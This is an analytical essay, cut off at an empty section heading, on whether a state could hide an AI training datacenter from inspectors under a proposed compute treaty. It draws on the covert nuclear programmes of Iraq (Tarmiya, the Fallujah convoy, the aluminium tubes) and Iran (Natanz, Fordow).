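# Hiding a State AI Datacenter from Treaty Inspectors, Compared with Hiding a Nuclear Site

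## What is being hidden, and from whom

Arms control agreements often require states to declare certain facilities and let inspectors visit them. A covert site is a facility that a state should have declared but hides from inspectors. The best-documented cases are nuclear. Iraq, Iran and Syria each secretly built nuclear facilities after joining the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which they promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

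Artificial intelligence (AI) has no comparable history, because no treaty limits it. Several groups have nonetheless drafted agreements that would cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI system. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task), which they think could cause human extinction. They also expect every party to want assurance that the others are not running secret projects. A government that signed such an agreement could leave one datacenter off its declaration and train AI there. Nobody has been in a position to try this, so the evidence on how it would go is indirect and comes from the nuclear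 cases, physics, trade records and experiments with AI hardware.

### What a bomb needs and what a model needs

A nuclear weapon needs kilograms of material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, and a state has two practical ways to get it.

One material used in bombs is enriched uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly with gas centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. Each machine raises the share only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them. Most power reactors use fuel below 5 percent and weapons use about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work is done at low percentages, so uranium at 60 percent needs little more work to reach weapons grade.

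The other route uses plutonium. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant extracts chemically from the used fuel. A state on this route has to hide a reactor and usually a reprocessing plant.

The quantities of nuclear material to be hidden are small. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives this as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Before the American and Israeli air strikes of June 2025, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to an IAEA estimate reported in tportal's *Nestao iranski uranij dovoljan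 za deset nuklearnih bombi*. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, up to trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves, in response to data. The usual measure of this calculation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. One chip would take far too long, so developers split the job among thousands of specialised chips. These must keep exchanging partial results, so they normally sit close together, joined by very fast cables. A colocated cluster has all the chips for a training run in one datacenter or campus. In a dispersed run, several distant sites share the work over ordinary networks. Developers would rarely choose this for convenience, but it could appeal to someone who does not want any one building to stand out.

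Chips differ in speed, so it helps to count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The chip alone draws up to 700 watts, but Nvidia rates the eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. On that basis, 100,000 H100s draw about 128 megawatts before cooling and between 130 and 150 megawatts with supporting equipment, about as much as 100,000 American homes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rounder figure of 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips, about a quarter lower. Almost all of the electricity becomes heat, which the operator has to remove from the building.

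### What safeguards check

The nuclear inspection system is based on the NPT, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Safeguards are the accounting, inspections and sampling the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts this material to weapons.

In practice this is a kind of bookkeeping, based on a physical inventory listing in which a facility itemises all its nuclear material by type, quantity, location and form (Krawec, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, 2026). Inspectors take their own measurements, and analysts compare them with the listing to look for a shortfall. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. The IAEA's totals for 2025 were nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium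 opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026).

This kind of accounting is good at detecting the diversion of declared material. If a state takes uranium out of a declared fuel plant and enriches it elsewhere, the plant's accounts no longer balance, and inspectors can ask why. But if the state mines or imports undeclared uranium and feeds it to an undeclared plant, the accounts at every declared site still balance, and even perfect inspections of those sites would find nothing wrong.

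The IAEA acknowledges on its web page *Additional Protocol* that its safeguards had worked well on declared material, but that experience in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s showed it was poorly equipped to find undeclared material. Between 1991 and 1993 its governing bodies reaffirmed that it had to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. A reform effort called Programme 93+2 followed. According to the NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, some experts thought existing agreements already gave the IAEA enough authority, through "special inspections", and that it only had to use it. As a compromise, the agency began some measures at once, such as using satellite images, and put those that needed new legal authority into a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997.

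A state that adopts the Protocol must disclose much more. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* lists research on the nuclear fuel cycle, every stage of that cycle from uranium mines to waste, and the manufacture and export of nuclear-related equipment. Centrifuges need parts, and records of those parts can point to an undeclared plant. Inspectors also get more access. An IAEA factsheet gives notice periods of two or 24 hours for any building on a nuclear site, and the IAEA's *Strengthening measures* includes the right to collect environmental samples, in effect dust, beyond the declared locations when the agency thinks it necessary. But the Protocol does not itself identify undeclared sites, so inspectors still need a reason to sample a particular warehouse.

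States choose whether to conclude a Protocol. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in mid-2025 and 144 had a Protocol in force. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports the agency's view that it can credibly assure others that nothing is undeclared only in states with both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol. In 2024, more than 25 years after the Protocol was introduced, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both, a little over half. For 61 others it could vouch only for declared material, because it lacked the evidence to conclude more, not because it was accusing them of hiding anything.

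### Who would be looking

The NPT requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The United States, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, has no legal obligation to accept safeguards, according to the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an official American analysis, and China is also exempt. Yet these two countries lead in AI, and Scher and colleagues put them at the head of their proposed coalition. The nuclear record shows how middle-sized states fared against inspectors supported by the great powers' intelligence services, but contains much less about a great power hiding something on its own territory from another great power. I expect a great power's site to be harder to detect, since a large country has more industry to hide it among and more ways to refuse a visit, but the safeguards record cannot confirm this.

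A state hiding an AI datacenter would have to hide it from other states as well as from international inspectors. States also check on each other without permission through national technical means, which are their own satellites and other remote sensors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors in 95 percent of cases, while treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors in about 47 percent. All ten clauses that forbade interference with national technical means came from two-party treaties. An AI agreement with Washington and Beijing at its core and many other members would probably need verification both by the parties themselves and by an institution, and Scher and colleagues allow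 for the two powers to verify independently.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence among the methods a state can use without the suspected state's consent. Datacenter inspections require that consent, and tracking devices inside chips require the manufacturers' cooperation. Even if it never let an inspector in, a government planning a covert site would have to evade these first methods from the day it ordered equipment.

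### What an AI agreement would limit

No treaty limiting AI training was in force in the autumn of 2026. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and six American technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The same month, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", which commits them only to talk. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist.

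Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found four that specify thresholds, all from 2025: the one by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The thresholds use two units. A limit in FLOP caps the total computation that goes into one model, while a limit in FLOP per second caps a cluster's speed and so, in effect, its size. The conversions into H100s below are approximate.

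| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Cluster banned above | Cluster licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
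| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 were trained with about 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so their ban would already have covered both. They set their threshold low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of capability.

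The size of the site a cheating state has to hide depends on these numbers. At 40 percent of rated speed, 1,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about a month but would need some eighty years to reach 10^27. So under the strictest draft, the covert site could be a building that draws between one and two megawatts. Under the loosest two, it would need to be close to the size of the 100,000-chip cluster described above and run for most of a year. People arguing about whether a state could hide an AI datacenter often don't specify its size, so they can disagree even when each is right about the size they have in mind.

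Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. That is two servers, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen chips are no threat by themselves, since they would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but the limit makes every larger group of chips either registered or illegal. The drawback is that inspectors must then look for something very small. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the permitted size shrinks, finding hidden capacity is the first part of any such agreement to fail.

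### Four tasks

Catching a covert site has four requirements that are easy to confuse: noticing the site, identifying what it is, proving a breach, and doing all three in time.

Noticing a site means that someone outside finds a reason to look at it, such as a new power line, an odd purchase or a remark by an engineer. Most of these leads turn out to be innocent. Identifying a site means working out what it is for, and people can notice a site without identifying it. A satellite may photograph a building many times before anyone connects it with centrifuges. A hidden AI training cluster is hard to identify for a different reason, because it may look exactly like a legal datacenter, and there are many of those.

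How hard it is to prove a violation depends largely on how the treaty is written. Wasil and colleagues distinguish unauthorised datacenters from unauthorised training runs. If the rule covers sites, as the 16-chip line does, an undeclared cluster is a violation whatever it was computing, just as an undeclared enrichment plant is a violation before it has enriched any uranium. If the rule only caps the computation in a training run, inspectors who find the cluster still have to establish what the chips did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare this problem with chemical weapons, noting that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

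Timeliness is the step with an official nuclear standard. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of this in a letter of 30 July 2025, when inspectors had lost access after the June strikes and their check on the declared stock was overdue. tportal reported that they still had not returned more than a year after the strikes. The sites had been noticed and identified long before, but that did not help determine where the uranium was.

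AI has no agreed equivalent of that month. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning before the violator gains any meaningful advantage, which in practice means before the training run ends. In one respect, late discovery is worse for AI than in the nuclear case. Inspectors who find a secret enrichment plant late can still look for the uranium, a physical stock of known mass. A finished model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive, and any copies remain after the cluster is shut down.

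## Iraq: enrichment plants found after 1991, weapons not found in 2003

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. By the late 1980s IAEA inspectors were visiting its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year, while physicists elsewhere on the site secretly developed a way to enrich uranium for bombs. The agency learned of this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991 and the ceasefire required it to accept far stricter inspections. Twelve years later the American and British governments made the opposite mistake and went to war partly over a nuclear programme that Iraq had ended in 1991.

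### The calutrons

The secret enrichment effort began after Israel bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha, in June 1981. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) reports that Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who ran the programme, later told inspectors that after the raid the government gave up on reactors, and therefore on plutonium, and turned to uranium. Davis and Kay both served on the 1991 inspection teams, and Kay led three of them, so their article is first-hand but also describes their own success.

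The Iraqis explored several enrichment methods at once. They dropped gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers, partly because they expected the purchases it required to attract attention. They put most of their effort into electromagnetic separation with machines called calutrons, which the United States had used for the first atomic bombs and then abandoned. Much of the design information was publicly available.

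A calutron makes a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms from a uranium compound and sends it through a strong magnetic field, which bends the beam into a circle. The radius of the circle grows with the square root of the atom's mass, so uranium-235 follows a circle with a radius about 0.6 percent smaller than uranium-238's and lands in a different collector. Iraq's larger machines had a radius of about a metre, which puts the two isotopes little more than a centimetre apart after half a turn.

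The method is slow because a beam carries so little material. Iraq designed its production machines for beams of 150 milliamps, each of which moves about 32 grams of natural uranium a day, containing less than a quarter of a gram of uranium-235. One beam running without a break would need about 300 years to collect the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity. A useful plant therefore needs dozens of machines with several beams each, and a great deal of electricity. Iraq had spare electricity because its large hydroelectric dams stood idle much of the time.

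Construction of the main plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris north of Baghdad, began in late 1987, according to *Nuclear*, the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. A Yugoslav firm put up the buildings to Iraqi specifications, and the Iraqis then used the plans to build a duplicate at Ash Sharqat, further north. Tarmiya's main hall had room for 70 separators. Installation started in January 1990, and when the bombing began a year later, eight were running and 17 were being assembled.

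Davis and Kay estimated that, at full design performance, the plant could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Iraq said the plant had actually made about 600 grams, enriched to an average of 4 percent. Davis and Kay did not know whether Iraq could have got all 70 machines working as designed, but they found the engineering excellent.

### A plant that nobody recognised

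Safeguards applied to the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, so inspectors went only to a few buildings at Tuwaitha. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), these were two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, and they took up not much more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated about the rest for years, but nobody gave the agency hard evidence. The IAEA had never used its power to call for a special inspection anywhere. Its directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services, and Davis and Kay think the agency would probably have rejected a tip from a government.

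Iraq also cheated inside the buildings it had declared. Its scientists put uranium into a display model of a fuel bundle, irradiated it in the Soviet-built reactor and separated about 3 grams of plutonium. They obtained another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. A bomb needs kilograms, so this was only practice, but inspectors regularly visited the reactor Iraq used.

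Iraq never declared Tarmiya, although the plant was large. The main hall measured about 80 by 120 metres, and the two buildings beside it contained 132 transformers of one megawatt each. The site's own substation could supply 175 megawatts, more than a cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw. The plant was less conspicuous because its power came through an underground line from a larger substation several kilometres away, and because it had neither air defences nor several rings of fencing. Inspectors later learned that the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone, so the plant didn't need its own perimeter.

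During the war, the coalition destroyed Iraq's main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, without knowing what it was. The analysts choosing targets thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. They learned that it was important partly by accident, when an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. Heavy air raids followed on Tarmiya and on Ash Sharqat, which had identical buildings.

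Davis and Kay attribute the failure to detect Iraq's calutrons mainly to expert assumptions. Specialists considered the technology unpromising and did not account for modern electronics when judging what the machines could do. The Iraqis had added microprocessors and fibre-optic controls, which let each machine run more than half the time. None of the materials or components was under export control, and Iraq bought what it needed abroad without revealing the program. Even after inspectors began uncovering the calutrons, some experts found it hard to believe that Iraq had committed so much to them.

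At least one outsider, Gsponer (2001), claims in *Iraq's calutrons* to have concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen this method. The claim rests on his own recollection, and it puts the decision three years before the date the Iraqis gave for their first work on calutrons. Even if he is right, his conclusion did not change what governments were looking for.

According to the Iraq Survey Group, the coalition also failed to find or attack two sites during the war: Rashdiya, the district of Baghdad where Iraq developed its centrifuges, and Al Furat, where it planned to build them. Davis and Kay point out that a cascade of 1,000 or more centrifuges, enough for several bombs a year, is relatively easy to hide. The coalition missed these smaller sites but bombed the plant with the 175-megawatt substation, without knowing what the plant was for.

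### The chase at Fallujah

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare everything connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The resolution sent in the IAEA and a new body, the UN Special Commission, to check. In theory inspectors could enter any facility in the country and stop all movement in or out of it. The teams included weapons specialists nominated by the five nuclear powers, and for the first time they worked partly from intelligence supplied by governments.

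Iraq first denied having any material usable in weapons. Its second declaration, on 27 April, listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium ore-processing plant but left out every enrichment and weapons site.

The first team arrived in mid-May and found Tuwaitha in ruins. Someone had stripped the buildings of equipment, wrecked some of them further after the bombing, scattered debris from elsewhere and burned records. Tarmiya was just as empty, but the Iraqis had not been able to hide its electrical system. Iraq said the site had manufactured transformers, but Thorne reports that the size of the electrical load and the rows of identical distribution cabinets did not fit that explanation. The team could rule out centrifuges and missiles but could not tell what the site was for.

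While the team was in the country, an Iraqi fled abroad and said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Veterans of the American wartime calutron programme then studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya and recognised what the building was for. At about the same time, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs, which were calutron magnets, near Tuwaitha and driving them away. The defector's account made sense of the other evidence, although on its own it would have been one man's word.

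The second team, under Kay, searched for the magnets. On 23 June it reached a military compound at Abu Ghraib, where the guards refused it entry. They let it in three days later, but by then the compound was empty. Until then, Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of every inspection it obstructed. On 28 June the team turned up unannounced at another compound, near Fallujah. Guards again kept it out but let some inspectors climb a water tower inside the fence, and from there they saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Colleagues drove 30 kilometres around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. Iraqi security men shot at them and searched them, but they kept the film. When the team demanded to see the trucks, Iraq produced a different convoy.

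Under threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq admitted on 7 July that it had worked on three methods of enrichment. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA, some imported and some extracted from its own phosphate ore. None of this uranium had ever been recorded in the accounts at Tuwaitha, so no recorded material was missing there.

### The seized files and Hussein Kamel

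Iraq still denied that it had wanted a bomb. In September a team of 45, again under Kay, went to Baghdad to find the programme's paperwork, which the Iraqis had been moving around since the inspections began. Acting on intelligence, the team entered a design centre at dawn on 23 September and found reports on an implosion weapon, in which explosives squeeze a core of fissile material until it detonates. The next day it found purchasing and personnel records in a building across the street from hotels where inspectors had stayed for months. Iraqi forces held the team in the car park for four days, until the two sides agreed that both could copy the papers.

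On 23 September Iraq took back most of the documents for about six hours and, by its own later account, removed those of the weapons design group. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' 1998 digest of inspection reports, records that inspectors still kept enough to prove that Al Atheer existed to develop and produce nuclear weapons. Iraq admitted this in October. The convoy had already proved that Iraq was hiding an enrichment programme, but inspectors needed the documents to prove that the uranium was for weapons.

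In November 1991, after these successes, the eighth team of IAEA inspectors recommended a gradual shift from searching to monitoring. Davis and Kay suspected that Iraq still had a hidden facility, because the centrifuges it had surrendered looked crude compared with the materials it admitted importing. Their suspicion was justified, since Iraq was concealing the role of Rashdiya and claiming that its centrifuge work had been a modest effort at Tuwaitha. In February 1992, however, another team investigated an allegation of an underground plutonium reactor and found no evidence of one.

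From August 1994 the IAEA kept a permanent monitoring group in Baghdad. By August 1996 it had carried out more than 600 inspections, most without warning, and had found nothing prohibited, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996). The inspectors were right that Iraq was no longer building anything. But for part of that time Iraq was hiding a large archive from them, which came to light only because of a family quarrel in the regime.

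Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had controlled the nuclear programme since the late 1980s, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Within weeks Iraq, presumably expecting him to talk, handed over documents that it said he had ordered withheld and stored at a farm. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* puts the total handed over at more than 500,000 pages and 17 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used for centrifuge rotors. Most of what the defection revealed therefore came from the Iraqi government's own disclosures.

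The most important disclosure was that Iraq, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, had started a crash programme to build one weapon from fuel that inspectors had been checking all along. It planned to take the highly enriched uranium out of its safeguarded research reactors and enrich some of it further in a cascade of 50 centrifuges. The Iraq Survey Group lists several obstacles that kept the programme from succeeding, including that the cascade did not yet exist. But the plan shows the weakness of twice-yearly visits, because even inspectors who counted perfectly could have arrived to find that the fuel had been gone for months.

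### The agreement that came out of Iraq

The Additional Protocol, which requires wider declarations and access, is largely a response to the discovery of Iraq's enrichment plants after 1991. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that Iraq's near success under the older safeguards drove policymakers to strengthen the system. He finds no known major failure in countries that have accepted both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol. That is encouraging, but he also counts few known attempts at serious cheating, and his list would omit any that went undetected.

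The Protocol gives inspectors much less power than they had in Iraq. It doesn't let them freeze traffic around a military base or take a ministry's files. Iraq accepted such terms because it had lost a war and was under sanctions. The Protocol also gives the host two or 24 hours' notice. In Iraq, six hours was enough to frustrate the inspectors, even though some complete magnet units weighed over 50 tonnes. AI servers would be far easier to truck away. Inspectors can sample the dust that enriched uranium leaves, but chips leave no comparable trace of what they have computed. An AI cluster would leave behind roughly what the first team found at Tarmiya, an empty building with too much electrical equipment.

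By 1998 the IAEA had what it called a technically coherent picture of Iraq's past programme and had found no sign that Iraq could still produce weapons material. It warned that finding no sign of forbidden activity did not prove there was none, and that it was prudent to assume Iraq had kept documents and some components. The inspectors left Iraq at the end of that year, and for the next four governments had to judge the country from outside.

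### The aluminium tubes

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate in which most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the case rested on Iraq's attempts to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres across. Foreign authorities had seized a shipment in June 2001. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy thought that use unlikely, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the wider conclusion as well.

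The CIA had grounds for its suspicion. Tubes of this kind were under international control because they could serve as centrifuge rotors. Iraq demanded very tight tolerances and careful packaging, which seemed excessive for a simple rocket, and Saddam reportedly took an interest. Iraq had also hidden its calutrons behind a story about transformers, which made the rocket explanation harder to accept. Analysts had underestimated Iraq in 1990 and had good reason to avoid repeating that mistake.

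The Iraq Survey Group concluded after the invasion that the best explanation for the tubes was an 81-millimetre artillery rocket copied from an Italian design. The rocket was inaccurate, and in 2000 a committee of engineers tried to improve it by tightening specifications, so that the mass of each tube could vary by only 30 grams. One engineer set a tolerance twice as strict as the rocket needed so that the tubes would be sure to pass military inspection. The order also included packaging rules because an earlier batch of German tubes had corroded outdoors. Together, these ordinary bureaucratic decisions produced an order that looked like one for centrifuge parts.

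Much of this comes from Iraqi officials whom the Survey Group questioned after the war. They had reason to deny a nuclear purpose, and some of their accounts conflict. The physical evidence is more convincing. Searchers found thousands of the tubes at a rocket factory. When imports failed, Iraq made its own tubes to looser standards and test-fired rockets built from them. The former head of the centrifuge programme thought nobody in Iraq could have redesigned a centrifuge around an 81-millimetre aluminium rotor. Jaffar conceded a centrifuge could be made from the tubes, but considered it impractical.

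The British government had also claimed that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had done so after 1991. It could document only one offer, from a Ugandan businessman in 2001, which Iraq turned down. Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican did visit Niger, a uranium exporter, but Jaffar said the purpose was to invite its president to Baghdad. Lord Butler's official review of British intelligence nonetheless judged in 2004 that the claim had been well founded, based on separate intelligence about the visit. The Survey Group and the Butler review agree that Iraq obtained no uranium.

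Informants made matters worse. Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who had worked in the programme before 1991 and left Iraq in 1994, presented himself as a leading figure in it. In July 2002 he told a US Senate committee, citing German intelligence, that Iraq had enough uranium to make three bombs by 2005. Former colleagues and some American specialists disputed that he had been so senior, and he had been out of the country for eight years. The Survey Group found that Iraq had produced no enriched uranium in that time and had no working plant to make it. Inspectors could check the 1991 engineer's account against a building within weeks, but nobody could check Hamza's claims that way while Iraq was closed to inspection.

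Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, and in two months the IAEA made 139 of them at some 106 locations. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, then told the Security Council that inspectors had found no forbidden nuclear activity in the buildings that satellite images showed as new or altered since 1998. He said the tubes would not suit centrifuges and were apparently for rockets, though the agency was still investigating (BreakingNews.ie summarised his report). The invasion still began in March 2003. Kay, who had caught the convoy at Fallujah, was the Survey Group's first leader. In January 2004 he told the Senate that nearly everyone, including himself, had been wrong about Iraq's weapons.

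The IAEA's cautious assumption of 1998 turned out to be right. Two scientists from the old enrichment programmes, including the former head of the centrifuge effort, had kept documents and components. These were remnants of a past programme, and intelligence agencies had mistaken other signs for evidence of an active one.

Some evidence remained ambiguous even after the Survey Group could search Iraq freely. In 2002 an Iraqi state company ordered a machine for balancing rotating parts, an essential step in making centrifuges, and paid for it through the atomic energy commission, which was not the normal channel. The Survey Group never learned why, but it could check the machine's specifications. The machine turned at 3,000 revolutions a minute, below the 5,000 at which UN controls began, and was meant for parts of up to several hundred kilograms, far heavier than a centrifuge rotor. Specifications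 would not show an inspector whether an unexplained order for AI chips was illicit, because legal datacenters use the same chips.

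## Iran: how Natanz and Fordow were found

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and, like Iraq, built enrichment plants without telling the IAEA. Its gas centrifuges were based on designs from a Pakistani smuggling network. Foreign governments learned of its two main plants, at Natanz and Fordow, before either had enriched any uranium, whereas Iraq was running calutrons at Tarmiya before anyone outside the country recognised the site as an enrichment plant.

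### The press conference of August 2002

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named two secret nuclear sites in central Iran, Natanz and Arak, at a press conference in Washington. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported the next day that the council had described Natanz as a nuclear fuel plant and Arak as a heavy water plant. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Such reactors are good at producing plutonium, so the two sites together suited both routes to a bomb, uranium and plutonium. Iran insisted that its work was peaceful.

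The group was right that both sites were nuclear but wrong about the purpose of Natanz, which was an enrichment plant. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published commercial satellite photographs and correctly argued that Natanz was most likely meant for centrifuges. Iran formally declared both sites in February 2003. An American official said IAEA officials who visited Natanz that month were "taken aback" by how advanced it was, according to a second 2006 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk.

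The NPT does not forbid enrichment or heavy water. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* explains that the problem was Iran's failure to disclose the work. The IAEA investigated, found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement and accused it of a "pattern of concealment".

### Who supplied the information

Several parties claim to have found Natanz. In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002), Jafarzadeh, the opposition group's spokesman, credited the group's research committee and the People's Mojahedin, an allied organisation with members inside Iran.

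American officials said they already knew about Natanz. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, set out the evidence in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). His main source is Mark Hibbs, a trade journalist, who reported in December 2002 that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant there for about a year, based on reconnaissance images and purchase records. Hibbs also reported that the United States had given the IAEA the coordinates, apparently around June 2002, two months before the press conference. Lewis thinks someone then leaked the information to the exiles, who got the details wrong. He also cites a report that the United States had recruited an informant inside the network that supplied Iran's centrifuges.

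According to Militarist Monitor's *The Vanishing Laptop Scoop*, senior Israeli intelligence officials told two authors that Israel had known about Natanz for a year and had kept quiet to protect its sources. An adviser to the son of Iran's last shah said "a friendly government" had offered the details to more than one opposition group, though he had a motive to say so because the People's Mojahedin were rivals of his camp.

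Nobody has settled who first found Natanz, and every witness had a reason to claim credit or deny it to others. Hibbs's report is the strongest evidence because he published it only four months after the press conference, and because ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, confirmed the date of the American tip. On that evidence, the United States had noticed Natanz by late 2001, so counting from the public revelation overstates by several months how long the plant stayed secret.

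### A second plant, inside a mountain

After Iran declared Natanz, the IAEA inspected it regularly. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports that by November 2009 Iran had installed nearly 8,700 centrifuges there, and inspectors had made 31 unannounced visits since March 2007. If Iran had tried to make weapons-grade uranium at Natanz, the inspectors would have noticed, and if it had expelled them, other governments would have guessed why. American officials explained at the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) that Iran's obvious option was therefore to build a second, secret plant. Intelligence agencies had spent several years looking for one for this reason.

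The Fordow site is about 20 kilometres north of the city of Qom, in tunnels on a base of the Revolutionary Guard, an elite branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. But Fordow was one of many tunnel sites that the United States was watching, according to Global Issues' *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009), and tunnels can have many purposes. Western agencies thought Fordow was a military storage site, according to a New York Times investigation published in The Irish Times as *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts* (2023).

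According to the investigation, the spy who identified Fordow was Alireza Akbari, a former Iranian deputy defence minister who allegedly began passing secrets to Britain in 2004. In April 2008 a British intelligence official flew to Tel Aviv and told the Israelis that Fordow was an enrichment plant. Iran hanged Akbari in January 2023. His family denies that he was a spy, Britain has never confirmed it, and much of the account rests on anonymous officials.

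It also conflicts with some of what American officials told reporters in 2009. They said they had known about the site for several years and had information "from the very beginning" that Iran meant it for centrifuges. Yet a person familiar with the full text of the 2007 American intelligence estimate told the Inter Press Service that it did not mention a second enrichment site. According to the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, prepared for the disclosure, American agencies reached high confidence about the site's purpose only in early 2009. Most likely, the agencies had watched the digging for years, learned its purpose from the British report and then looked for confirmation. They may also have had earlier sources that they have never disclosed.

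In a 2009 cable to American embassies, *Existence of a Covert Uranium Enrichment Facility in Iran*, the U.S. State Department said that only the most senior officials of Iran's own Atomic Energy Organisation knew of the Fordow site. It also said the United States was monitoring "many suspect sites" in the country. Agencies looking for a secret datacenter would probably have even more sites to monitor.

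### Why the agencies waited

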